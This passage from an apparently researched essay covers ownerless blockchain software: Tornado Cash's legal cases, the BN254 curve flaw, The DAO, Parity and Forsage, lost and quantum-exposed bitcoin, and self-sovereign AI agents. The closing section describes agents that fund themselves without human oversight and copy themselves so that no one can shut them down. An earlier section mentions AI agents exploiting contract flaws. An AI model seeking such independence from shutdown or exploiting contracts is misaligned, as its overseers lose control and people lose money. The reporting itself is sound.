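Some block producers kept including Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions were announced, and the weekly share of blocks containing them generally rose. That share is imperfect evidence about censorship because it also rises when people use the mixer more. But Brownworth and colleagues found little sign that users had trouble getting transactions through, and they cite earlier research that measured delays of only seconds.

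Tornado Cash transactions are barely slowed when only some block builders refuse them, because a rejected transaction can go into a later block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If willing builders produce only one block in ten, a transaction waits two minutes on average. The chance that it is still waiting after ten minutes, or 50 blocks, is 0.9^50, about half a percent. To stop the mixer, nearly every builder and proposer would have to refuse its transactions, or nodes would have to reject other people's blocks that contain them.

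Brownworth and colleagues nonetheless call this resistance fragile. In August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and several large builders then began leaving Tornado Cash transactions out of their blocks. After the ruling, two builders produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to learn what the law required. Money doesn't seem to have motivated those who continued, since blocks with Tornado Cash transactions tended to pay lower fees, and the study attributes their choice to principle.

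If those two builders had also stopped, transactions would have taken longer, but the remaining builders could still have included them, as could any proposer who built its own block.

### Can a government block property that nobody owns?

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions began. They lost in Texas in 2023 and won on appeal in November 2024, when the Fifth Circuit decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

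US sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash was an organisation made up of its founders, developers and token holders, and that it owned the pools because it had created them, promoted them and profited from their use. The Treasury's rules define property to include contracts and services. The government argued that each pool was a standing offer, like a vending machine, that each user accepted.

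The judges held that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the immutable pools. Even the North Korean hackers targeted by the sanctions could go on using the code. The pools were not contracts in the legal sense either, because there was no other party to make an agreement with. The court also found that they were not a service, because it regarded them as tools that people use. It accepted that the government had good reason to worry about money laundering but said that Congress would have to update the law.

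The decision covered only the immutable contracts, not the parts of the project that somebody still controlled. The Treasury nevertheless removed the whole project from its sanctions list in March 2025. In April the Texas court ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it again.

The sanctions could never have stopped the contract from running, so the ruling mainly affected the exchanges, access providers and builders that had blocked Tornado Cash because the contract's addresses were on the sanctions list. Without the listing, they lost their main legal reason to block it.

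### Prosecuting the authors

Governments could still arrest the developers. Dutch police detained Alexey Pertsev within days of the sanctions, and in May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. In 2023, US prosecutors charged another founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

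Prosecutors argue that Storm and his partners ran a business, and that the immutable pools were only one part of it. They paid to host the website, set up the relayer system and held TORN tokens, whose value depended on the mixer's popularity. They knew that thieves, including North Korean hackers, were using it. Prosecutors say the partners could have screened users through the parts they still controlled but chose to keep profiting.

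Storm's lawyers say that he wrote and published privacy software that many people used lawfully, and that he never held users' money and could not move, freeze or return it. They argue that a money transmitter must control the money it transmits, and that knowing criminals use a tool is different from conspiring with them. They also say that screening on the website would have achieved little, because criminals could have used the contract directly.

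Before the trial, the judge rejected the argument about control, ruling that a business can transmit money without having custody of it. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge and deadlocked on the other two. A retrial on those counts is set for April 2027, and Storm's motion for acquittal is still pending.

Deposits and withdrawals continued after the main websites closed, which gives the defence some support on the last point. But use fell by roughly 70 percent, which supports the prosecution, since the website and other services around the contract evidently mattered to most users. The arrests and convictions had no effect on the contract.

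### A flaw that nobody can repair

On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso published a warning on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes the warning's main finding: "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers."

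BN254, also known as BN256, is an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding a point to itself a huge number of times is quick with the right shortcuts, but working out that number from the result should take far longer than anyone could wait. The public values from Tornado Cash's 2020 ceremony are points on BN254, and only the difficulty of this reverse calculation hides the secrets used to generate them. Anyone who recovered those secrets could forge a proof and withdraw money without having deposited any.

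*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe because they use other curves. *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026) links the announcement to rapid AI-powered advances in cryptography, which had already caused cryptocurrency prices to fall sharply.

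It is less clear how soon anyone could carry out an attack. Harrison quotes Drake as saying that well-resourced attackers may soon be able to forge a proof for less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Tornado Cash holds. CoinLab describes such attacks as already within their reach, but notes that nobody had reported one. The account of Privacy Pools, a newer mixer that uses the same curve, argued in a post Harrison links to that an attack would need more storage than exists on Earth and that there was "no practical break today".

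Drake also warned that a single forged proof could drain Tornado Cash. Each withdrawal pays out at most 100 ether, so an attacker would need thousands of forged proofs. Drake probably meant that the difficult calculation has to succeed only once. An attacker who had the ceremony's secrets could then produce more forgeries with very little computation.

The usual remedy would be to install a new verifier based on a stronger curve. The operator key allowed this until the developers gave it up in 2020. Token holders can't vote for a replacement, and a court order to the developers would make no difference. Some other applications that use BN254 can upgrade through a vote, and Privacy Pools plans to upgrade its second version. Its first version is immutable, so the project has asked depositors to move their money.

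Ethereum's community could in principle intervene by changing the network's rules, as it did after the DAO theft in 2016. One crude option would be to disable the BN254 routine that Ethereum provides to contracts. That would stop forgers, but the pools could no longer check genuine proofs either, so every depositor's money would be stuck. Rescuing the money would take a special rule for these contracts, and many people use Ethereum because it doesn't make such exceptions.

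Depositors can therefore protect themselves only by withdrawing their money. The Foundation told them to do this calmly over the following weeks, moving each deposit in a separate transaction to a new address they control. It also warned them about fake recovery services and told them never to share a deposit note, because anyone who has the note can take the deposit.

Users withdrew about $7.4 million in the first three hours. For a time there was a withdrawal from the 100-ether pool roughly every two minutes, compared with an average of about one every half hour from all the ether pools together after the 2022 sanctions. By 7 December Chainalysis had counted $28.5 million in withdrawals, about 6 percent of the $460 million that Harrison gives as the total across all currencies before the warning. Chainalysis called it the largest and most sustained outflow since the sanctions.

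As users leave, those who remain lose privacy because their transactions are mixed with fewer others. The flaw itself seems less of a threat to anonymity for now, because a forged proof lets a thief take money from the pool but does not reveal who made earlier withdrawals. Still, Jakub Gregus, whose project had just lost $2.2 million to a hacker, threatened that investigators would unmask Tornado Cash users within months.

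Each withdrawal also makes an attack less worthwhile by leaving less to steal. But some depositors have died, lost their notes or missed the warning, and their money will stay in the pools until somebody has the means to forge a proof.

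## The DAO, Parity and Forsage, contracts that outlived control

Tornado Cash depositors can't count on Ethereum's community to rewrite the blockchain for them, although it did so in 2016 for investors in The DAO. It later refused to do the same for the owners of 587 wallets that one user had frozen by destroying a contract made by the software company Parity. US authorities charged the people behind the pyramid scheme Forsage but could not remove its contracts.

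### A theft reversed by changing Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. Investors bought its tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. An investor who disagreed with the others could split off and move their share of the ether into a new "child" contract.

In June 2016 an attacker found a flaw in The DAO's split function. The contract paid out before it reduced the investor's balance, and one of its payments triggered the attacker's code, which requested the same split again while the balance was unchanged. By repeating this, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether into a child contract. AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), an investor's blog post, values the theft at roughly $40 million, while Ethereum's own timeline gives $60 million. The figures probably differ because the price of ether fell after the attack.

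The attacker could not spend the money immediately because The DAO's rules locked ether in a new child contract for about four weeks. In the meantime, according to Fortune (2016), friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to steal the money back and partly succeeded.

Ethereum's developers first considered a soft fork, which tightens the network's rules. Miners, who added blocks to the chain at the time, would have refused any transaction that moved The DAO's ether. This would have frozen the money without returning it. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the community for its views on the plan. The developers dropped it after researchers noticed that anyone could overload the miners with long calculations ending in a forbidden transaction. The miners would have had to run the calculations and then discard the results without collecting a fee.

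The remaining option was a hard fork, a change that makes the network accept something its old rules forbid. Nodes running the old software reject the new blocks, so the chain splits in two unless everyone upgrades. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) described new software containing a list of accounts, including The DAO and all its child DAOs. At block 1,920,000, every upgraded node would move all the ether in those accounts to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The fork changed only the balances, without requiring anyone's signature, and left The DAO's flawed code as it was.

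Wilcke, who worked on the widely used node software Geth, wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single organisation could make this decision. Developers had to write the new software, miners and node operators had to run it, and exchanges had to decide which of the two chains' coins to call ether.

A vote weighted by each voter's ether holdings decided whether Geth would join the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87 percent in favour. That is a share of the ether held by people who chose to vote, so it may not reflect what most users wanted. With joining as the default, anyone who installed the update without changing its settings joined the fork.

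The fork took place on 20 July. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that about 85 percent of miners were working on the new chain. The fork moved about 12 million ether, and investors had already collected 4.5 million of it. Fortune describes all 12 million as coming from the hackers' accounts, but Buterin's report shows that some came from a contract where the friendly hackers had secured money.

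Opponents argued that the fork broke Ethereum's main promise. They said the attacker had only used functions that the contract offered, and that if a majority could undo one transaction it disliked, it could undo others. Some opponents kept running the old rules, and their chain, where the theft was never reversed, became known as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had ether before the fork now had the same amount on both chains.

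The split also let a stranger copy a signed payment from one chain and submit it on the other, where it would also be valid because the chains shared a history and a transaction format. Buterin warned users of the old chain to guard against this. A week later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) wrote that the Foundation would put its resources into the new chain but had never opposed others using the code to run their own chains. The old record survives on Ethereum Classic, which is still running even though 85 percent of miners backed the hard fork.

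### How one user froze 587 wallets

Parity made a popular multi-signature wallet, a contract that releases money only when several key holders agree. Qureshi explains that putting code on Ethereum costs money, so programmers save by having many contracts use the code of one shared contract, called a library. Each Parity wallet was a small contract that held its owners' ether and relied on the library for nearly everything else, including withdrawals.

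Parity deployed a new version of the library on 20 July 2017, just after thieves had exploited a flaw in the old one. The library was itself written like a wallet, with a field for an owner, which Parity left blank. Anyone could therefore claim ownership for more than three months, until November. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a user called devops199 was the first to call the function that set the owner, and so became the library's owner. The user then called its self-destruct function, which deleted the code, but said this was an accident.

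Every wallet still had the library's address built in, but the code at that address was gone. The owners could still sign transactions with their private keys, but the wallets had no working function left to pay out the money. In a report quoted by Sophos, Parity counted 587 affected wallets containing 513,774 ether, worth about $170 million at that week's price of $330.50.

### Why the Parity wallets stayed frozen

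In December 2017 Parity proposed four versions of a rule that would let people revive destroyed contracts by placing new code at the old address. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals’ Potential Problems* (2017) warned the next day about security risks. Under any general rule of this kind, the new code could differ from the old, so users who had checked a contract before trusting it could later find a different program at the same address.

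A narrower proposal in 2018, EIP-999 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 999), would have restored only the Parity library. CoinDesk's *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune* quotes a developer named Johnson in support of it. He favoured helping people when the cost was low compared with the sum lost, the owner was clear and the money was definitely stuck, and he thought the Parity wallets met all three conditions. The change was also technically simpler than the earlier proposals.

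Critics mostly objected to the precedent. In the forum discussion *EIP-999*, one wrote that returning half a million lost coins to circulation would take value from everyone else who held ether, and that the rescue would let a special minority decide which transactions counted. Another asked how many other people had lost ether through mistakes, and who would choose which of them to help. The second critic also feared bribery, because Parity and its blockchain project Polkadot stood to gain so much. A vote weighted by ether holdings went against the proposal, the developers never adopted it, and the ether is still locked.

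Restoring the library would have been technically no harder than moving The DAO's money, but the politics were different. The 2016 fork moved about 15 percent of all the ether then in existence, so a large part of the community had money at stake, whereas the Parity wallets held about half a percent. The DAO's investors were also racing a thief who would soon be able to spend the coins. Nobody had profited from the Parity freeze, and reversing it would be no harder a year later, so there was no deadline. By 2018 the community had also seen a disputed fork produce a rival chain.

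Because of these differences, a hard fork may not be a reliable way to stop harmful contracts. It has worked against a contract on Ethereum, but many of the people who had to agree to it were also victims.

### The end of self-destruct

Ethereum's Dencun upgrade in March 2024 restricted the self-destruct instruction that devops199 used. The instruction still sends a contract's ether to a chosen address, but it now deletes the contract's code and data only if the same transaction created the contract.

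Under this rule, the Parity library would have survived and the wallets would have kept working. The change did not restore contracts that people had already destroyed.

The upgrade also closed a loophole that let developers replace a program that looked unchangeable. If a contract had been deployed in a certain way, its developer could destroy it and then put different code at the same address. The attacker who took over Tornado Cash's voting system in 2023 used this trick.

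The drawback is that a developer who finds a flaw in a deployed contract can no longer delete the contract. The developer can still pause it or move the money out, but only if the original code included a function for doing so.

### Forsage, a pyramid scheme in code

Forsage launched on Ethereum on 31 January 2020 and was the network's second most active contract for much of that summer. Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021) could study it in unusual detail because every payment was public. For *Forsage*, they downloaded the blockchain up to 14 January 2021 and picked out the 3.27 million transactions sent to the main contract, about 1.5 percent of all contract calls on Ethereum in that period.

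They also tried to work out the rules by reading the code, which Forsage's promoters had published as proof of honesty, but it was too confusing to follow. So the researchers built a simulator that ran the contract on a private copy of Ethereum, sent it test transactions and drew the results. The analysis took a professional engineer weeks, so the published code gave ordinary investors little protection.

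A newcomer paid at least 0.05 ether, split equally between two schemes. Each scheme had 12 levels, starting at 0.025 ether and doubling in price each time, so buying every level in a scheme cost 102.375 ether. Participants earned money mainly by recruiting. To recover the price of a level, they had to bring in three people in one scheme and six in the other. The level was then blocked, and they earned nothing more from it until they bought the next one.

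When somebody joined, the contract paid their recruiter. If the recruiter's level was blocked, it checked that person's own recruiter, and so on up the pyramid until it reached someone it could pay. The creator's account, at the top, had every level free of charge and could never be blocked, so it received the payment if nobody below it could. The contract placed anyone who joined without naming a recruiter directly under the creator.

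Of the 1.04 million addresses that took part in Forsage, only 11.8 percent made a profit. The others lost 305,785 ether, an average of 0.33 each. The creator's account made 5,410 ether, and the 1,000 most profitable addresses took half of all the gains. One person can use several addresses, so these are not exact counts of people, but the US Justice Department later reached a similar result. Its *United States v. Vladimir Okhotnikov et al* states that over 80 percent of investors in the Ethereum scheme got back less than they put in and over half never received a payment.

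Kell and colleagues' figures also show that Forsage's participants paid all the fees for running it. The winners gained 265,619 ether in total, about 40,000 less than the losers lost. The contract passed on each payment within the same transaction and kept nothing, so the missing ether must have gone on network fees. The average fee supports this, because 3.27 million transactions at 0.0116 ether each come to about 38,000 ether. Ethereum's miners therefore earned about seven times as much from Forsage as its creator's account did.

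### What the charges could reach

Four of the ten most popular English-language videos about Forsage included the claim that nobody could stop it. This seems to have been true of the main contract. Only two of its functions changed anything, one to register a participant and the other to buy a level. It had no shutdown function, so even its creator could not have obeyed an order to switch it off.

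The Philippine securities regulator ordered Forsage to stop in September 2020, and its operators replied that they were outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The US state of Montana issued its own order in March 2021. Kell and colleagues saw little effect from the Philippine warnings. The promoters had meanwhile launched more contracts on Ethereum and on Tron, a rival blockchain. An imitator had copied the original contract onto Tron, where the copy took in about $14 million.

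On 1 August 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged 11 people, including four founders, over the Forsage scheme, which SEC (2022) says raised more than $300 million. A federal grand jury indicted the founders in February 2023, when prosecutors put the total at $340 million. Prosecutors also allege that one of the later contracts secretly diverted investors' money to the founders. Thailand extradited one founder, Olena Oblamska, in May 2026, and she pleaded not guilty. Her trial was set for 10 November. The other three were still at large in May, according to The Block's *Alleged Forsage co-founder extradited from Thailand, pleads not guilty* (2026).

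The charges probably did not end the scheme. Prosecutors date it from January 2020 to mid-2022, so it was already winding down when the SEC acted. By then the founders had moved on to new ventures. The SEC's complaint, quoted in BehindMLM's *SEC charges eleven Forsage scammers with securities fraud*, describes two successor platforms with similar rules, one of which was built on a new contract and also known as New Forsage. On a smaller scale, Kell and colleagues had already seen activity on the original contract fall as newer ones opened.

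Forsage's original contract is still on Ethereum. Sourcify, a public registry that compares published source code with the code on the blockchain, confirmed a match in August 2024, two years after the SEC's charges. Anyone can still pay to join, but the contract can pay people only with money from newcomers, so it has nothing to distribute without promoters to attract them. Newcomers came because of the website, the videos and the hundreds of thousands of people in chat groups.

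Kell and colleagues thought cryptocurrency exchanges could do more than warnings had. If exchanges refused to deal with the few addresses that took most of the profit, the owners of those addresses would find it harder to turn their ether into ordinary money. But an investigator at a large exchange told them it would be unjust to hold a customer's funds without a request from the police or a court.

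### Idle contracts and the money inside them

A contract does nothing until somebody calls it. A service that appears to run automatically, such as one that makes a payment every Friday, depends on somebody's computer to send the call and pay the fee. If that person stops sending calls, the payments stop, although the contract can still make them. The number of contracts on Ethereum is therefore a very poor measure of how much ownerless software is running there.

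Counting the contracts that have an owner is also hard. Marino and Juels (2025) write in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that in most cases nobody can delete or alter a contract's code. But fixed code can still give somebody power over the contract. The companies behind some stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady price, can freeze money held at particular addresses. Many developers also use a proxy, a fixed contract that forwards each call to another contract and lets an administrator change which one. The Parity wallets forwarded calls in a similar way, but nobody could change the destination.

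An outsider can often read an administrator's address from the blockchain, but the blockchain does not show whether anyone still has the key. A contract whose code allows changes may therefore have no one who can make them.

The main danger to an abandoned contract that holds money is theft. Its code stays public, so people can search it for flaws for as long as the network exists, and a thief needs only enough ether to pay the transaction fee. The DAO had help from friendly hackers, thousands of attentive investors and a four-week delay. An abandoned contract may have nobody watching it, and if its code has no pause function, a person who notices a theft can only try to get the remaining money out before the thief does.

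Forsage and the Parity wallets are safe from this kind of theft, but for unwelcome reasons. Forsage's main contract has no balance to steal because it passed all the money on. The Parity wallets contain a fortune, but neither the owners nor a thief can withdraw it.

Searching old code for flaws takes skilled work, which may have protected contracts with small balances. Marino and Juels list exploiting contract flaws among the strategies open to AI agents, and cite several studies of this from 2025 and 2026. A thief can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, as Kell and colleagues did with Forsage, and see whether an attack works before anyone else knows about it. If AI systems can do in hours what took the Kell team's engineer weeks, old contracts holding a few thousand dollars become worth checking, and the people who wrote them may be unable to repair them and unaware that they still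 hold anything.

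## Bitcoin wallets whose keys are lost

When people lose the key to a bitcoin wallet, nobody can sign a payment from it, even though the network still works and would accept one at any time. The owners of the frozen Parity wallets, by contrast, still have their keys, but the code that would pay them is gone.

These cases are evidence about whether anyone else could take the money held by a program that has lost its owner. A wallet runs no code, so they don't help us learn how to stop such a program.

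### Why nobody can issue a new key

Bitcoin's ledger lists amounts of coin, each with a condition for spending it. The condition is usually a signature made with a particular private key, a number picked at random from about 10^77 possibilities. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains that anyone who loses the key loses the coins, because nobody can feasibly generate the same key again.

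A bank can reset a forgotten password because it keeps the accounts and uses the password only to recognise the customer. No company keeps Bitcoin's accounts in this way, and only the owner ever had the key, so nobody can replace a lost one. Customers of an exchange such as Coinbase are an exception, because the exchange holds the keys itself and can let them back in.

A court can rule on who owns some coins and order a person who has the key to hand it over, but it has nobody to order if the key no longer exists. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) considers whether US states could use their unclaimed property laws, which let them take over abandoned assets from the business that holds them. It concludes that nobody in the Bitcoin network clearly counts as the holder. Erasing the oldest coins from the record would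 mean redoing more than a decade of mining. The remaining option is to change the rules by wide agreement, as Ethereum did after the DAO theft.

### Estimates of the losses

The best-known estimate of how much bitcoin has been lost comes from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) reported the company's range of 2.78 to 3.79 million bitcoin, or 17 to 23 percent of the coins that existed then.

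To estimate how many bitcoins were lost, Chainalysis grouped coins by age and by how recently they had moved. It presumed that coins mined in 2017 were safe. For coins that had moved within the past year, it searched the internet for reports of losses and counted 2 percent as lost. Most of the estimated losses were among coins from Bitcoin's first two years and coins that long-term investors had held for two to seven years. For the investors' coins, Chainalysis used clues such as the split that created Bitcoin Cash in August 2017. Holders received as much of the new currency as they had in bitcoin, which gave some long-inactive owners a reason to make a transaction. The low estimate assumes that 30 percent of the investors' coins were lost. Outsiders can't check the full method because Chainalysis kept it confidential.

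Both ends of the range also include about a million bitcoin belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, who fell silent in 2011. These coins are only assumed to be lost, and they make up a quarter of the high estimate and more than a third of the low one.

Unchained Capital, a bitcoin financial services company, reached a similar total in 2018 by another method, and *Phoenix* (2021) cites a 2019 study that put the loss at 20 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to Crypto Asset Recovery's *What Percentage of Lost Bitcoin Might be Recoverable?*, the Chainalysis and Unchained estimates both assume that a certain share of coins that have not moved for a long time is lost.

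*Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up* (Roberts, 2024) describes a simpler count that Chainalysis published in 2024. About 1.8 million bitcoin sat in 1.75 million wallets that had been inactive for a decade or more. Adding Satoshi's coins, now estimated at 1.1 million, brought the total to 2.9 million. This count includes owners who still have their keys and leaves out anyone who lost a key after 2014, so it could overstate or understate losses. It also can't show whether losses have risen or fallen since 2017, because the definition changed.

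There seems to be no better estimate of lost bitcoin than the 2017 range. Nygaard (2026) found in *Lost Bitcoin* that most reports still quote it, although about 20.1 million bitcoin now exist.

Provable losses are much smaller than the estimated total. People sometimes send coins to a burn address, which somebody made up without generating a key. *Bitcoin Burn Addresses* (2025) identified 7,905 of these, containing 3,197.61 bitcoin. That was 0.016 percent of the supply and roughly 1/900 of Chainalysis's low estimate of lost bitcoin.

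### Old wallets that woke up

A silent wallet, like a silent botnet, may still have an owner, and only a payment can show that somebody has the key.

In April 2024 a wallet became active after nearly 14 years. Roberts puts the amount at $50 million but the profit at just over $3 million, on coins once worth less than a cent each. The wallet therefore probably held 50 bitcoin, the standard reward for mining a block in the early years.

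Many old wallets become active again, but they are a small share of the total. In one typical week that March, 172 did. At that rate, about 9,000 would become active in a year, or half a percent of the 1.75 million.

Some wallets that appear lost can still be used. CoinLab's *About 245,000 BTC Left 'Lost' Wallets Tracked Since 2018* (2026) reports that an independent developer rechecked 92,076 addresses that had been inactive for at least six years. The owners, or others with the keys, had since spent about 245,000 bitcoin from 9,990 of those addresses (about one in nine), including 95,845 bitcoin in 2025.

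Between 3 and 7 December 2026, the holder of wallets from 2009 and 2010 moved 18,450 bitcoin, worth $879 million, to a newer type of address. The amount equals 369 mining rewards of 50 bitcoin. According to CoinLab's *Early bitcoin miner moves 18,450 BTC ($879M), then pauses* (2026), analysts saw the move as a precaution against quantum computers, not a sale. The transfers began the day after the US government warned of weaknesses in some current cryptography.

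A scare of this kind is a better test of whether coins are lost than years of calm, because it gives owners who still have their keys a strong reason to move their coins. If most of the other coins from those years have not moved by the end of 2027, it will be more reasonable to treat them as lost, though some owners may have missed the news.

### Passwords, weak keys and a $15 billion seizure

Sometimes the owner has lost only a password. Wallet software often keeps the private key in an encrypted file, and anyone with a copy of the file can try as many passwords as they like. Some devices limit the number of attempts. Nygaard describes an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive, whose owner has two attempts left. Another owner threw away a hard drive with the key to 7,500 bitcoin and would first have to find the drive in a landfill.

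In 2024 the hardware specialist Joe Grand described how he and a colleague had opened a wallet containing 43.6 bitcoin, locked since 2013. The owner had created a 20-character password with RoboForm, a password manager whose older versions derived passwords from the computer's date and time. Grand and his colleague set the clock back to the likely period and generated the passwords RoboForm would have produced then.

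Some private keys have the same weakness. In 2023 researchers calling themselves Milk Sad reported that a wallet tool, Libbitcoin Explorer, had been generating keys from a random number of only 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion starting values. An ordinary computer can try them all, work out the address for each, and check which addresses hold coins.

The largest seizure of bitcoin may involve keys of this kind. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn asked a court to forfeit about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. They alleged that the coins came from fraud and money laundering by Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They said that Chen had personally held the keys and that the coins were already in US custody, but did not explain how the government had obtained them.

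Blockchain analysts traced the coins to LuBian, a mining business whose wallets somebody had emptied in December 2020. The Milk Sad researchers found that LuBian had used similarly weak keys. That would explain how an outsider could have emptied the wallets, but not who did it or how the US government got the coins. A Chinese state cybersecurity centre has accused the United States of carrying out the 2020 hack. US agents could instead have found the keys on a seized device, or obtained them from an insider or the original thief.

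In each of these cases the key, or enough information to reconstruct it, still existed somewhere. The forfeiture proceedings could give the US government legal title to the coins, but moving them required a valid signature. A program that spends its own money must also keep its key where it can use it, so police who get into the right machine could probably take the money too. If they wiped the machine without copying the key, no one could spend the money. Losing its money would stop a program only if it had to pay to keep running, and Conficker had no such expenses.

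### Coins exposed to quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate a private key from the matching public key, which threatens coins whose public keys are visible. Bitcoin's earliest transactions wrote the public key directly into the ledger. Most later address types show only a hash of it until the owner first spends from the address, so a lost coin at one of these addresses is fairly safe if its owner never spent from it.

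Babbush and colleagues count 1.7 million bitcoin in the earliest format, most of it unmoved since 2009. Across all formats, they find about 2.3 million bitcoin that have exposed public keys and have been inactive for at least five years. Including coins with active owners raises the total to 6.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (2026), but those owners can move their coins to safer addresses.

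No existing quantum computer is large enough for the attack. Babbush and colleagues estimate that it would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the machine's basic units, and that a fast design could derive a key in about nine minutes. If the 1.7 million coins are mostly held 50 to a key, there are about 34,000 keys, and one machine would take about seven months to derive them.

Software updates cannot protect these coins and keep them spendable, because moving them to a safer address requires the missing key. Bitcoin's users are considering the first three options below, and Babbush and colleagues propose the fourth.

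| Option | What would happen | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Nothing | Whoever derives a key can take the coins | Leaves property rights and the fixed supply alone | Criminals or hostile states could get the money, and large sales could depress the price |
| Burn | After a set date, the network rejects payments from exposed old addresses | Nobody can steal the coins or flood the market | Confiscates the coins of owners who miss the date |
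| Hourglass | The network limits such payments, for example to one per block | Slows sales without confiscating anything | Thieves still get the coins |
| Bad Sidechain | Recovered coins go to a separate blockchain, where owners can claim them with other evidence | Returns the most money to its owners | Complicated, and people must agree on what counts as proof |

Hourglass's limit of one payment per block might achieve little against a single attacker. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so the limit would barely slow a machine that needs nine minutes for each key. It would matter more against several machines. The sidechain's most widely available proof of ownership is the list of words from which modern wallets derive their keys. Wallets did not use such lists in 2009, so the owners of the oldest coins would need other evidence.

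Burn is the most disputed option because the network cannot distinguish a lost key from an owner who has not moved their coins. Until this December, the early miner's 18,450 bitcoin looked as lost as the coins around them. But that miner acted within days of a warning, and a freeze would presumably come with years of notice. Notice would not help an owner in prison, an heir who has not found the key, or someone still trying to remember a password.

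Bitcoin could adopt Burn or Hourglass through a soft fork, without splitting the chain, if a decisive majority of miners and node operators agreed. Governments could hardly impose a freeze by themselves. If one country told its miners to reject payments from the affected wallets, miners elsewhere could still include them, as Ethereum's block builders did with Tornado Cash transactions.

Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments legalise the salvage of old coins, much as they regulate the recovery of sunken treasure. They also urge Bitcoin's users to burn the coins. They argue that if salvage remains illegal, only criminals and hostile states will take them. The argument is reasonable, but most of the researchers work at Google's quantum computing laboratory, and legal salvage would create a market for the machines Google is trying to build.

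Nobody has frozen any coins yet. An informal poll at a 2025 conference in San Francisco found roughly equal support for Do Nothing, Burn and Hourglass. In December 2026, nine developers promised draft proposals for quantum-resistant signatures by the end of January 2027. These would let owners who have their keys move their coins somewhere safer, but would not settle what happens to the rest. *Bitcoin's Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem* (Smith, 2026) lists avoiding what would amount to seizure among the hardest parts of the upgrade. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns a large amount of bitcoin, rejects a freeze, according to *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026). *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Rob Hamilton, head of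 the bitcoin insurer AnchorWatch, also rejects a freeze and wants Satoshi's coins left alone.

### The December 2026 warnings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards.

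Bitcoin's signatures rely on an elliptic curve called secp256k1. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies did not say whether the mathematics behind those signatures was affected. Two days later the New York Times reported that the weakness did involve elliptic curves, and one of its sources said that only a weaker version appeared to be exposed. Stone's *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (2026) relays this report and adds that no laboratory or agency has said that Bitcoin's curve is affected. The Ethereum Foundation declared a different curve insecure, the one that Tornado Cash uses.

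There is therefore no public evidence that the findings endanger bitcoin wallets. If somebody found a practical attack on secp256k1 that ran on ordinary computers rather than quantum ones, the coins with visible public keys would be the easiest targets. Stone considers fake offers to "migrate" people's coins a bigger risk to ordinary holders for now.

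## AI agents that pay for their own running

A bitcoin wallet costs nothing to keep after its owner dies, but an AI agent has to pay for the computer and the language model it runs on. Few agents have public financial records, and in those records, customer payments cover only a small part of the cost. The best-studied agents ran on Spore.fun, a platform where they raised money by issuing tokens. The first agent there had 13 descendants, and all of them were gone within about five months.

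### What a self-sovereign agent needs

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight. It obtains and spends enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself to other machines, so that no single company or government can easily shut it down. It can also change its methods when conditions change.

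An agent can have some of these properties without the others. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent may pay all its own bills and still run on a single rented server. The hosting company can then stop the agent by shutting down the server, however much money the agent has.

An agent needs a wallet to hold money. Banks want a customer with a legal identity, but any program can create a cryptocurrency wallet by generating a private key. The agent may still not fully control the money in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), notes that automatic payments between agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which the main issuers can freeze.

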